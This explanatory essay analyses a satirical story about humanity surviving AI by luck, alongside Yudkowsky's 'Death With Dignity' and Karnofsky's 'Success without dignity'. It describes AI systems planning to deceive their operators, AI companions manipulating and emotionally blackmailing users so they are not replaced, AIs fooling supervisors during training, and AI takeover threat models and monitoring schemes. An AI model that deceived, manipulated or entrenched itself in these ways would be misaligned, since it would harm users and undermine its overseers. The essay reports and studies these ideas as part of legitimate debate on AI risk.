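# "Survival without dignity": L Rudolf L's story of muddling through the AI transition

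## The story, its author and the phrase "death with dignity"

"Survival without dignity" is a satirical short story about artificial intelligence by L Rudolf L, a blogger who works in AI. He wrote it for his blog, No Set Gauge, and also posted it on 4 November 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have argued for years about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. It takes about fifteen minutes to read and is almost entirely dialogue. The narrator wakes in a hospital bed, and a middle-aged man named Anthony tells him that he has been out for 21 years and that it is January 2045. The narrator remembers 2024 as a year of looming catastrophes, so he is surprised that humans and hospitals still exist, and he spends the rest of the story asking how that came about. Anthony's account involves visa queues, zoning law, a craze for the Amish and a lot of luck. No one in it ever has a plan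 that fits the size of the problem, which is roughly what people mean by "muddling through".

The author also writes seriously about AI. In *About*, a page on an earlier blog of his, LRudL mentions a background in machine learning research and work on startups meant to make AI more likely to go well. That blog also has a category for posts that serve no purpose except that he finds them funny. He now publishes as Rudolf Laine. Reletter's directory entry *No Set Gauge* lists a series of essays by Laine on whether humans should hand their decisions over to AI, and TIME's *Rudolf Laine* credits him as co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, a collection of essays on the economic transition to human-level AI.

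Nobody in the story explains the title. It would probably have reminded regular LessWrong readers of "death with dignity", a phrase that Eliezer Yudkowsky had made notorious on the same forum in 2022. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He is one of the field's best-known pessimists.

### What Yudkowsky predicted

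On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He opened by predicting that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard to solve it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend.

Yudkowsky then described how the failure might happen inside a company. Suppose Chris Olah's research into what neural networks compute internally lets someone at DeepMind notice that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, but nobody knows, because spotting such a plan does not tell you how to build a system that has none. The project continues because the warning is uncertain, competitors are close behind, and stopping would not help anyway if the pessimists are right. He added that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy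 the world perhaps a year later.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that no known method of alignment would work. If that is true, competition between companies is enough to lead to the conclusion. Yudkowsky hardly argued for the premise in this post. He had discussed it at length in written conversations with other researchers, which MIRI began to publish in November 2021, but one commenter still complained that he had never properly explained why he had become more pessimistic.

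The date made it hard to know how seriously to take any of this. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then that it previews what he might need to say if matters ever got so desperate, and finally that the reader should choose which world to live in by working out what is true. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote in a comment that only the title and that last answer were jokes, and that the rest was what Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had both endorsed the comment.

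The history of the phrase supports him. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects Yudkowsky's earlier uses of it, which begin in November 2021 in serious technical discussions. He mostly used it to compare ways of failing. For example, operators might train an AI on simple tasks to accept correction and hold back some harder tasks as a test. Training on the test tasks as well is one undignified way to die, since the operators can then learn nothing from the test. Seeing bad behaviour on the test and going ahead anyway is worse, and never having thought of a test is worse still.

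### Dignity as a quantity

In ordinary English, "death with dignity" belongs to the debate over assisted dying, where it means meeting death on one's own terms. In his post, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that humanity should give up in the same spirit, though many people have taken that to be his advice. The first question he asks himself there is whether dignity means accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He calls the idea ridiculous because it would do nothing for humanity's log odds of survival.

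Log odds are the unit in which he measured dignity. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

With base 2 the unit is the bit, and gaining one bit means doubling the odds. Yudkowsky's "dignity points" are gains on this scale. He joked that a project which doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0% earns one bit. (Taken literally that makes no sense, because a true zero has no finite log odds. He meant chances so small that they round to zero.)

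A project that raises humanity's chances from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 49, which is slightly more than a doubling and so about one bit. A project that raises them from 50% to 67% also roughly doubles the odds and adds about one bit, although it adds 17 percentage points instead of one.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
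| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 17 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Probability plotted against log odds forms an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Yudkowsky called it the logistic success curve and placed humanity deep in the flat part at the bottom, where even good work barely changes the probability.

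Anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should care about percentage points, but one reason to count in bits is that they add up. Starting from 0.1%, ten projects that each add one bit would raise the chance of survival to about 51%. The first project adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds 17, but the tenth could not add that much without the other nine. The value of an early bit therefore depends on whether other people will supply the rest, and Yudkowsky did not think they would. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits, more bad news to lower the chance of survival further, and then everyone to die.

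His other reason was emotional. A person who can only be satisfied by saving the world will find it hard to keep working once the world looks lost, but they might still be able to gain a bit of log odds. Oddly, Yudkowsky did not live entirely by this measure himself. He wrote in the post that he had worked hardest, to the point of burning out, when survival seemed nearer 50%, and that he was now taking some time off, which is how someone counting percentage points would behave.

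Even people at MIRI disagreed about where humanity sits on the curve. Bensinger had surveyed the research staff about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are not many, and Bensinger warned that they might be unrepresentative. Still, if those figures are read as the chance that humanity fails, one more bit raises the chance of success by about 17 percentage points on the most hopeful estimate and about two on the gloomiest, so colleagues who agreed about everything else could reasonably disagree about how much effort to make.

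### What the rule forbids

Much of the post is about what desperate people should not do. The first is to act as if a convenient assumption were true. Someone has a scheme that will probably fail, and reasons that since everyone dies if it fails, they may as well assume it works. Yudkowsky's most basic objection was that this is not how a world survives. If help comes, it will probably not be the particular stroke of luck that someone assumed, and people who have stopped facing the facts will be in no position to use it. He added that in practice people do this repeatedly, assuming away each new unpleasant fact, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of existing. He allowed that there might be an expected-utility argument for one such bet in a lifetime. He also thought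 that such schemes drain resources from better work and tend to do active harm.

This seems right as a warning about habits of mind. But he overstated the next step, that a plan in an unfamiliar domain that looks 40% likely to work has a 0% chance in practice. If 40% really meant zero, almost nobody would have a good reason to try anything. Bensinger said that such zeros were just Yudkowsky's colloquial way of writing, which is the charitable reading.

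Yudkowsky was equally firm about lying. When an imaginary questioner suggests telling everyone that things are fine, to prevent panic and attract money, he replies that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they lose the ability to coordinate just when it might finally help. He reasons similarly about robbing a bank to feed the poor. Someone who can really foresee consequences will see the ones that make it a bad idea, and someone who can't should stick to ordinary morality. He also writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," meaning that the end of the world doesn't excuse a crime that wouldn't prevent it.

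An idea about luck connects these rules. Yudkowsky did not rule out survival, because he thought his model of the situation might be wrong in a way that made things easier. He called such a surprise a miracle. But he expected it to help only people who still saw the facts accurately, could trust each other and had already built up skills and resources. On this account, acting with dignity also prepares people to use a miracle, without assuming that one will come.

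### The quarrel over the attitude

The post drew more than 500 comments. The best-known objection came from a user called AI_WAIFU, who opened with an obscenity and said that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. AI_WAIFU did not expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and thought the post would push readers into useless gloom. Bensinger replied that he loved both the comment and the post. He thought they guarded against opposite failures, since Yudkowsky was worried about people who lose sight of reality and AI_WAIFU about people who lose the will to work. Because minds differ, he said, people should try both attitudes and keep whichever one helps, and he would not recommend Yudkowsky's framing to everyone.

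Another user, Vaniver, defended the post by describing someone who decides early in life to build a time machine, because it would be immensely valuable, and then can't bear to drop the project as the evidence against it mounts. Such a person would do better to choose a more modest goal, perhaps inventing a flying car. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's point about facing facts, but it is a weaker reply to AI_WAIFU, who had said explicitly that the odds didn't matter.

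The disagreement was narrower than its tone suggests. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a LessWrong user's post, grants that humanity is probably doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival. It objects that "dying with dignity" sounds depressing and would make that aim harder to pursue. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player with only one out left should play as though it will come. This advice is close to the convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky had forbidden. He could fairly reply that card players, unlike people trying to survive AI, know what is in the deck.

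The discussion did not settle which attitude works better, and a comment thread probably could not have. One reader said that the post had helped convince him to try to solve alignment himself, and another said that seeing it so popular felt like going crazy. These reports fit Bensinger's view that people respond differently, but the readers who chose to comment were not a representative sample.

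### The title of the story

If L Rudolf L's title does allude to all this, it reverses the phrase. The people in the story behave foolishly and live, whereas Yudkowsky asked people to behave well in a world that would probably die. He also thought that a miracle would help only people who had prepared for one, but Anthony describes one lucky accident after another, nearly all of them happening to people who had prepared for nothing.

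This is an interpretation of the title, though, since the story never mentions Yudkowsky. The title's wording is closer to "Success without dignity", a 2023 post in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already argued that humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe largely by luck.

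## How humanity survives in the story, step by step

As Anthony recounts the history of 2024 to 2045, the narrator usually hears about a new development and names the catastrophe that ought to follow, and Anthony explains which rule, fashion or accident prevented it. Many of the rules are real, down to the numbers. L Rudolf L usually stretches one definition, such as who counts as an immigrant or what counts as a tribe, and then has everyone apply the rule strictly. The jokes also reverse a common complaint among people in technology, that visa backlogs and planning disputes hold back progress, by having humanity survive because of those delays.

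### AIs in the visa queue

The trouble starts with AI companions. A human friend has quirks and wants things in return, whereas a company can keep adjusting a companion until it pleases one particular person, so relationships become the first important activity in which AI outdoes people. Some users fall so deeply in love that they name their AI partners in their wills, and their lobbying wins AIs legal personhood. Anthony finds this unremarkable, because companies have been legal persons since the Supreme Court case Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad in 1886. (Strictly, the court did not decide that question. The chief justice remarked before the argument that the justices all thought the Fourteenth Amendment covered corporations, and the court reporter put the remark in his published summary, which later judges cited.)

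Meanwhile OpenAI wants to build a computing cluster that would draw several gigawatts, but it can't get the power supply approved in America. According to Anthony, the only legal test its GPT-5o model failed on release was filing a valid environmental impact statement for a Californian energy project. So OpenAI builds its "Hypercluster" in the United Arab Emirates. Horrified, the narrator asks whether nobody listened to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* warned against putting such clusters in Gulf dictatorships. Anthony replies that people did read it, and that it livened up their dinner parties. Some board members try to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over the move. A week later he is running an oversight consortium with the initials MANIAC, which slowly becomes OpenAI's parent company. OpenAI's real board fired Altman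 in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

In 2027 and 2028 AIs take American jobs at an enormous rate. They can own property and they run on foreign hardware, so the narrator expects economic disaster and an AI takeover. Instead, the threatened workers form a political bloc, which finds that existing law already comes close to banning AI workers. AIs are already legal persons, and a court rules in 2029 that an AI is "born" where its makers train it. An AI trained in Abu Dhabi is therefore a foreigner and needs an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. The government issues 65,000 of these a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees.

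AIs now wait years for an embassy interview, which they must attend in person, so companies build the first good walking robots. The robots stand in the street outside the embassy in Abu Dhabi and 3D-print themselves new fingerprints between interviews. Another rule requires a separate visa for each kind of work, so a very productive AI counts as several employees. The visa rules remove the danger from AI, along with nearly all its economic benefit. Safety research suffers too, because no politician dares to propose an exemption for AIs that work on alignment.

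The two H-1B caps are real, and USCIS (2026), the agency that handles the petitions, announced on 17 July 2026 that it had received enough to fill both the 65,000 and 20,000 caps for the coming fiscal year. But applicants face a lottery more than a queue. Bloomberg Law reported in *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) that the March 2026 draw was the first to favour senior and highly paid workers, which would presumably hurt an AI whose main attraction is its price. National Law Review's *USCIS Reaches FY 2027 H-1B Cap* (2026) notes that some petitions are exempt from the cap. The exempt employers include universities and nonprofit research organisations, so the real law already contains much of the exemption for alignment work that Anthony calls politically impossible.

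The larger stretch is that a foreign AI would need an H-1B, which is permission to work in the United States. An engineer who stays in Abu Dhabi and sends code to a firm in Ohio doesn't need one, and a model on a server in Abu Dhabi is in much the same position. Legal personhood wouldn't make the AI an immigrant either, since foreign companies are legal persons and sell to Americans without visas. To keep foreign AIs out, a government would probably have to write a new law about imported services.

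H-1B policy has become stricter since 2024, though none of the changes concern software. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B workers from abroad. A judge struck it down as an illegal tax, according to Accounting Today's *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). Trump renewed the original charge in September although a court had blocked it, as Anderson reported in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026).

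The move to the Emirates was a better guess. Six months after the story appeared, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest planned outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). OpenAI then promised a 1-gigawatt cluster there, with the first 200 megawatts running in 2026 (*Introducing Stargate UAE*).

But permits did not drive the company out of America. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the three largest operating AI data centres were all American: Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*, 2026). Local politics may still slow them down. Days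 after the November 2026 midterms, OpenAI promised in a "community compact" to change how it builds, and began calling its data centres "compute campuses" (Combs, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, 2026).

### Companions on tourist visas

AI companions do no productive work, so in the story they can enter on tourist visas for 180 days a year. The government then has to decide when two AIs are the same AI. The Supreme Court settles the matter in 2030, in United States v Approximately 650 Million Instances of OpenAI i2-preview-006. The name follows real practice. When the American government tries to confiscate goods, it sues the goods themselves, as in the 2008 case United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins. Under the ruling, an AI remains the same AI if the user's relationship with it would count as the same relationship were the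 AI a human. Users submit transcripts of their intimate conversations, and AIs at the Bureau of Consular Affairs judge them.

The narrator sees a loophole in alternating between two partners, but the companions won't allow it. L Rudolf L borrows here from instrumental convergence, a standard argument about dangerous AI that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. A companion that aims only to please its user can't do so once the user has left, so it learns to protect its place by using its emotional hold to stop the user from ever trying a rival.

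This jealousy ends the AI race. The visa rules have already ruined the market for AI workers, so most of the industry's profits come from companions. Customers can no longer switch companions, so a company would gain nothing from a better model, especially since the existing companions already please people about as well as anything could. The companies collect their fixed shares and publish some alignment research.

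The drawback is that emotional blackmail becomes a normal part of life for half of each year, though people start talking to each other again in the other half. Nobody finds out whether the AIs spare humanity out of affection or because they can't yet run a chip supply chain without people, and the question becomes the most overused plot in the romantic comedies of the 2030s.

Border officers usually admit real visitors to the United States for up to six months at a time, and visitors can apply to extend their stay, but there is no fixed allowance of 180 days a year. People do become attached to AI. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer AI companions to remind children every three hours to take a break. The industry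 shows no sign of the freeze that Anthony describes. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site.

### Spies who are afraid of embarrassment

The AIs that read the transcripts keep no memories, but Emirati intelligence has a secret way into the Hypercluster. Iran has one into the Emirates' systems, and Israel has a dozen into Iran's. Soon every state can read every other state's secrets, and the narrator expects the worst.

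Anthony compares the outcome to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. In the story, the threat is to whoever signs the order for an attack. The victims will know who signed it and will publish the most embarrassing thing that person has ever said or done, so officials fret and recommend more committees. Governments can also see exactly what weapons their rivals have, which prevents scares like the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In exchange, neither governments nor private citizens have any secrets left.

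Anthony's deterrent depends on attackers preferring to hack data centres rather than fire missiles at them. Real Iranian attacks physically damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Anonymous sources said in September that the Emirates would probably spread most of the planned campus across the country and might put parts of it underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was going ahead as planned. OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, as Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy,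 government, investment* (2026).

### Obedient, but only to the law

When the narrator asks whether anyone solved alignment, Anthony says it turned out to be possible one domain at a time. Enough data and dull engineering could make an AI behave well in one domain, but the good behaviour didn't carry over to others. Companies found only legal compliance worth the expense.

The AIs of the 2030s obey the law but can otherwise have any goals. An AI companion, for example, can manipulate its user as long as no law forbids it. The story's ending depends entirely on this safeguard, which is much weaker than alignment in the usual sense.

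China stays out of the race at first because its leaders care most about stability, and they see social chaos in America with no economic gain. Anthony dates this to the late 2030s, which can't be right, because he also says China is competing hard by 2035.

### A solar flare and a war of mirrors

In 2033, AI helps astronomers predict a huge solar flare ten days ahead. The authorities spend those days telling people not to panic. The public responds somewhat better, by looking for people to copy who seem likely to survive without electricity. They choose the Amish, Christian communities who avoid most modern technology and also look charming on TikTok.

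Scammers with AI tools soon pose as Amish influencers, and their audiences demand proof. Anyone can move to a village and start digging within a day, but having a family of five takes years, so a large family becomes the best evidence of being Amish and a mark of status. Large families stay fashionable even after they are no longer needed as proof, and birth rates recover.

The flare shuts down the grid across the Americas and parts of Europe and Africa for weeks or months, causing major famines. With millions at risk of starvation, Western countries rebuild their heavy industry faster than any subsidy could have made them, and they drop trade barriers because they need the imports. Robot soldiers and drone swarms arrive in time to deter China from attacking Taiwan. The data centres in the Gulf keep running throughout. Obesity falls because people pedal bicycles to charge their phones so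 they can talk to their AI partners.

Anthony's precedent, the Carrington Event of September 1859, was real. The English astronomer Richard Carrington saw a solar flare, and within a day a magnetic storm disrupted telegraph lines in Europe and North America. But Anthony confuses flares with the clouds of charged particles that sometimes follow them. A flare's radiation reaches Earth in about eight minutes and mainly disturbs radio on the sunlit side. Damage to power grids comes from the particles, which usually arrive one to three days later, and it depends more on a country's latitude than on whether it is facing the sun. Anthony also says such an event wipes out many satellites, but then has everyone online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In February 2022 SpaceX lost up to 40 newly launched Starlink satellites to a fairly minor magnetic storm.

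Once the recovery is under way, every major power turns to nanotechnology, and the West, China, the Emirates and a libertarian city in the Caribbean all develop military nanobots in late 2035 or early 2036. The narrator imagines self-copying swarms that eat everything in their path, which is an old fear, but Anthony explains that this would waste energy and that mirrors make a better weapon. The powers deploy vast numbers of tiny solar-powered reflectors in the upper atmosphere, which can focus sunlight on a target. Defence is easier than attack, so the armies hold fixed lines in the sky, as in the First World War, and burn each other's robots to no effect. The fighting wastes enormous resources, but the mirrors reflect enough sunlight to end global warming.

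Scientists have studied cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with fine particles in the stratosphere. This method leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so temperatures would rise quickly if the cooling stopped. In the story, global warming would presumably return if the nanobot armies stopped fighting.

### California law in space

By 2038 a superintelligent AI from the Caribbean city has launched self-copying machines into space. Within 15 years they will have taken the other planets apart to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures most of its light, and the Earth will freeze. The narrator works out that he has eight years left.

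Fortunately this AI obeys Californian law, because companies in California trained it. L Rudolf L doesn't explain how that fits with the AI's Caribbean origin, but perhaps the city built on a Californian model. SpaceX, which has had people on Mars since 2031, invokes two Californian laws on consulting indigenous tribes, SB 18 of 2004 and AB 52 of 2014. The colonists argue that they are the indigenous tribe of Mars and that its untouched landscape is sacred to them. Newspaper articles that call the space race a religion of the technology elite help their case. The AI accepts the argument.

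Neither SB 18 nor AB 52 gives a tribe a veto. SB 18 applies when a city or county adopts or amends its general plan or a specific plan, or designates open space. According to the state's *Tribal Consultation Checklist* (2022), the local government asks the Native American Heritage Commission which tribes have traditional lands in the area and notifies those tribes, which then have 90 days to request a consultation. AB 52 also requires consultation on individual projects that fall under the California Environmental Quality Act. That consultation ends when the parties agree, or when one of them concludes, in good faith and after reasonable effort, that they can't.

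While legislators were still writing SB 18, builders complained that it would let tribes veto development, and its sponsors simplified it, as *California sacred site bill slimmed down* (2004) reported. The Environmental Law Institute's *SB 18 History* dates the rewritten bill to June 2004 and the governor's signature to 29 September. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reported that the new text did not necessarily require anyone to follow a tribe's recommendations.

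Consultation still has some force. In 2025, the California Court of Appeal set aside the city of Clearlake's approval of a hotel project after the Koi Nation sued over the city's failure to consult it properly. SB 1326, a bill before the legislature in 2026, would go further. According to the National Law Review, the bill as drafted appears to make agencies adopt any protective measure that a tribe proposes during consultation, unless substantial evidence shows that the measure isn't feasible.

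A real lawyer for the superintelligence could simply argue that the environmental act doesn't apply. The act covers projects that public agencies carry out or approve, and nobody has asked an agency for permission to dismantle Mars. It also protects only Californian tribes on the Heritage Commission's list. The colonists would probably lose in court, but they only have to convince the AI, which is applying the law to itself.

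The tribal argument fails for the other planets, where SpaceX has no settlers. SpaceX announced a move from California to Texas in 2024, but in the story it has moved its headquarters back, and a fictional federal law puts developments in space under the rules of a company's home state. So Californian zoning applies wherever a few people live, and residents can challenge any development that spoils their view. (In reality, California recognises no general right to a view, although some cities protect views by ordinance.) SpaceX races to build holiday homes for billionaires on Mercury, in the clouds of Venus and on the moons of Jupiter, until the AI can't gather enough material for its sphere without spoiling somebody's view.

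The American government spends several percent of GDP on this, and Elon Musk holds up the work until a few countries adopt Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, as a reserve currency. The red tape that saves the planets resembles the environmental paperwork that drove the Hypercluster out of America.

### The pandemic

The narrator says he is glad that civilisation came through without an AI, nuclear, biological, climate or fertility catastrophe. Anthony then remembers that he forgot to mention the 2035 pandemic, which happened because nobody had done much to prepare after COVID. The best estimate is that it killed 1.3 billion people, about one in seven of the world's population on current projections. Most of the narrator's extended family are among the dead.

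No rule or fashion blocked this danger, and Anthony mentions no benefit from it. L Rudolf L also hid it well, since Anthony has already described 2035 at length as the year of the nanobots. The news changes the hospital scene too, because the narrator now learns that he needs a vaccine and two weeks of quarantine before he can leave the room. Anthony turns on the television for him and leaves. The headline is about President Altman, whose agenda is back on track after a breakdown in talks with the United Amish Party.

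## Can a civilisation survive by muddling through?

Just before he remembers the pandemic in *Survival without dignity*, Anthony defends the absurdity of everything he has described. He says that stirrups may have led Europe into feudalism and the Black Death may have helped end it. The great powers kept fighting until nuclear weapons made war between them too terrible, and then they nearly used those weapons by accident several times. "History has always been more like this than you might think," he says, and he sees no reason to expect anything better when history speeds up.

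His medieval examples are shaky. The historian Lynn White Jr. argued in 1962 that stirrups let a rider charge with a lance without falling off, so Frankish rulers wanted expensive cavalry and gave out land to pay for it. Other historians soon objected that there was little evidence the Franks fought this way so early. The Black Death did help peasants in much of western Europe, because the survivors could demand better terms, but in much of eastern Europe lords tightened serfdom over the following centuries. These opposite results of the same disaster support Anthony's view that history is hard to predict, but they give little reason to expect that accidents will turn out well.

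The nuclear near-accidents are better documented. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down on its parachute and went through most of the steps to detonation. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought an electrical short during the break-up could easily have bypassed it.

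So Anthony is right that the country was lucky, but his phrase "random flukes of chance" leaves out the engineers who had put the switch there to stop the bomb from going off by accident. Goldsboro fits Yudkowsky's picture, in which luck helps people who have prepared, at least as well as it fits Anthony's. The danger was also limited. The explosion would have killed a great many people, but the United States would have survived and could have investigated it.

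### Karnofsky's case for luck

Holden Karnofsky made a serious version of Anthony's argument in *Success without dignity* (2023), partly as a reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the groups working on the danger of misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and have no very surprising insights. He thought humanity would still have a more than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

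Karnofsky thought the burden of proof lay with the pessimists. A takeover is a fairly specific event, and the conditions of a minimal-dignity future leave a great deal open, so anyone nearly certain of a takeover needs a strong argument. He had not heard one, but he still tried to describe how success might come about, dividing the task into two problems.

The initial alignment problem is to build AI that is roughly as capable as a human and also safe. Karnofsky thought this might be fiendishly hard or might be trivial. Much depends on how often an AI gets a better score in training by fooling its supervisors. It also matters whether they approve each step of its work or only the final result, since an AI judged on results has more room to learn deception. In 2023 the best models had learned mostly by predicting human text, with very little reinforcement learning (training by reward). Karnofsky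 found that encouraging, because such a model might already understand well what people mean by an instruction, and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that meaning.

He also listed precautions that would need luck but no breakthrough. Companies could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have human judges check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could attack their own systems to look for bad behaviour, and might do so just to avoid lawsuits. They might even find a way to train a model on its internal states, for example by penalising those associated with dishonesty.

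Even once safe AI of this kind exists, somebody can still build a more powerful system or build one less carefully, which Karnofsky called the deployment problem. But by then there would be huge numbers of safe AIs to help. They might find a cheap method of alignment that also works for stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. They might also repair security holes so well that people could contain even very capable AIs. Any of these could leave misaligned AIs heavily outnumbered, and Karnofsky thought people should be optimistic from there, though not certain.

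Karnofsky considered three objections. AI might quickly pass human level before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. It might be very hard to build even a human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely. If any one would be fatal and they are independent, the chance that all three are false is at least one in eight, which is close to his 10%, though he didn't calculate it that way.

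In the passage closest to L Rudolf L's story, Karnofsky wrote that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up, including organisations he had helped to build. His other examples were the eradication of smallpox, recent progress in solar power, and the absence of any nuclear explosion outside tests since 1945. He expected society to handle AI in the same way, leaving many good ideas unused, with even the best companies doing silly things. Such flawed efforts may still work, as a bed net full of holes may still prevent malaria.

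None of this was meant as a reason to relax. If humanity is near the steep middle of the success curve, modest improvements help a lot, including dull ones such as better security or a good reputation with regulators. Karnofsky suspected that some people disliked that sort of work and so preferred to believe that only a brilliant insight could help.

Karnofsky admitted that parts of the essay were vague, and one of its hopeful premises has since weakened. He had guessed that training would come to rely more on outcomes, and it did. OpenAI's o1, which Anthony mentions at the start of the story, learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and other companies soon adopted similar methods. This removes part of the luck Karnofsky was hoping for, though it doesn't refute him. A reader of *Success without dignity* had a broader complaint, that society doesn't seem to be getting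 better at cleaning up after its inventions. The reader wrote that social media companies made comparatively little effort to prevent the harm they might do to society.

### Muddling through on purpose

The phrase "muddling through" has a more respectable history than the story suggests. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, used it for a method that he thought sensible officials already followed. His first example is an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator would rank everything that society values, list every possible policy, from central control of all prices to a completely free market, and calculate which is best. Nobody can do that, so a real administrator picks a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compares a few familiar options.

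Lindblom called the theoretical ideal the "root" method and the practical one the "branch" method. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains that officials using the branch method mostly consider policies that differ slightly from the current one. They make a small change, see what happens and adjust. Lindblom expected each policy to fail in some respects, but officials can usually correct a mistake before it does lasting harm if the steps are small.

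Hardly anything in Anthony's history works like this. The workers who push AIs into the visa queue are a little like the interest groups in Lindblom's account, since they notice a harm and press for a remedy, but they are worried about jobs. Nobody changes the visa rules to see whether AI becomes less dangerous, and nobody adjusts them afterwards. Anthony says that nobody can ever reform immigration rules. When humanity does learn of a danger in advance, as with the solar flare, the authorities waste the warning.

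The political scientist Yehezkel Dror pointed out in 1964 that Lindblom's method suits only situations where existing policy works reasonably well and neither the problem nor the tools for dealing with it are changing much. With advanced AI, both would probably change too much. Feedback is an even greater difficulty, because nobody could adjust the policy after a completed takeover. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, makes this point in the title of his 2026 essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

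Karnofsky's hopes depend on feedback, since his watchdogs and demonstrations of danger would have to warn people while they can still act. Lindblom's kind of muddling might work if AI passes through the human range slowly enough, but if that takes a few months, humanity would need something closer to Anthony's kind.

### How lucky is too lucky?

Yudkowsky's 2022 post gives reasons to doubt stories like Anthony's. He thought even the miracles he allowed for were unlikely, since surprises seldom make a hard problem easier. He also expected that if humanity did survive, it would not be because of a harebrained scheme. In the story, the billionaires' holiday homes are a very harebrained scheme that works.

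Karnofsky could reply that a pleasant surprise is improbable only to someone who already trusts the pessimistic model. Someone who doesn't know whether alignment is hard has no reason to call it a miracle if it turns out to be easy. The argument then returns to how good Yudkowsky's model is, which is probably what it should be about.

The story has a more obvious weakness, which is that so many lucky things have to happen. By one count there are six:

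- Visa law keeps AIs out of most jobs.
- Jealous companions end the commercial race.
- Embarrassment stops governments from using each other's secrets.
- Robot armies arrive in time to deter China.
- The nanobot war ends in a stalemate.
- The superintelligence accepts the arguments about Mars and the other planets.

If each of the six has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. The 50% is arbitrary, and it seems too high for the last item.

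But 1 in 64 is the chance of this particular history. Every detailed history is improbable, including the one that really happened, and humanity might have escaped each danger in some other way. Suppose that each of the six dangers has two possible rescues, and that each rescue independently has a 50% chance of working. Then humanity has a 75% chance of getting past any one danger and an 18% chance of getting past all six. With three possible rescues for each danger, the chance of getting past all six rises to 45%. The chance of survival therefore depends heavily on the number of possible rescues, which we can't learn from a story that follows only one path.

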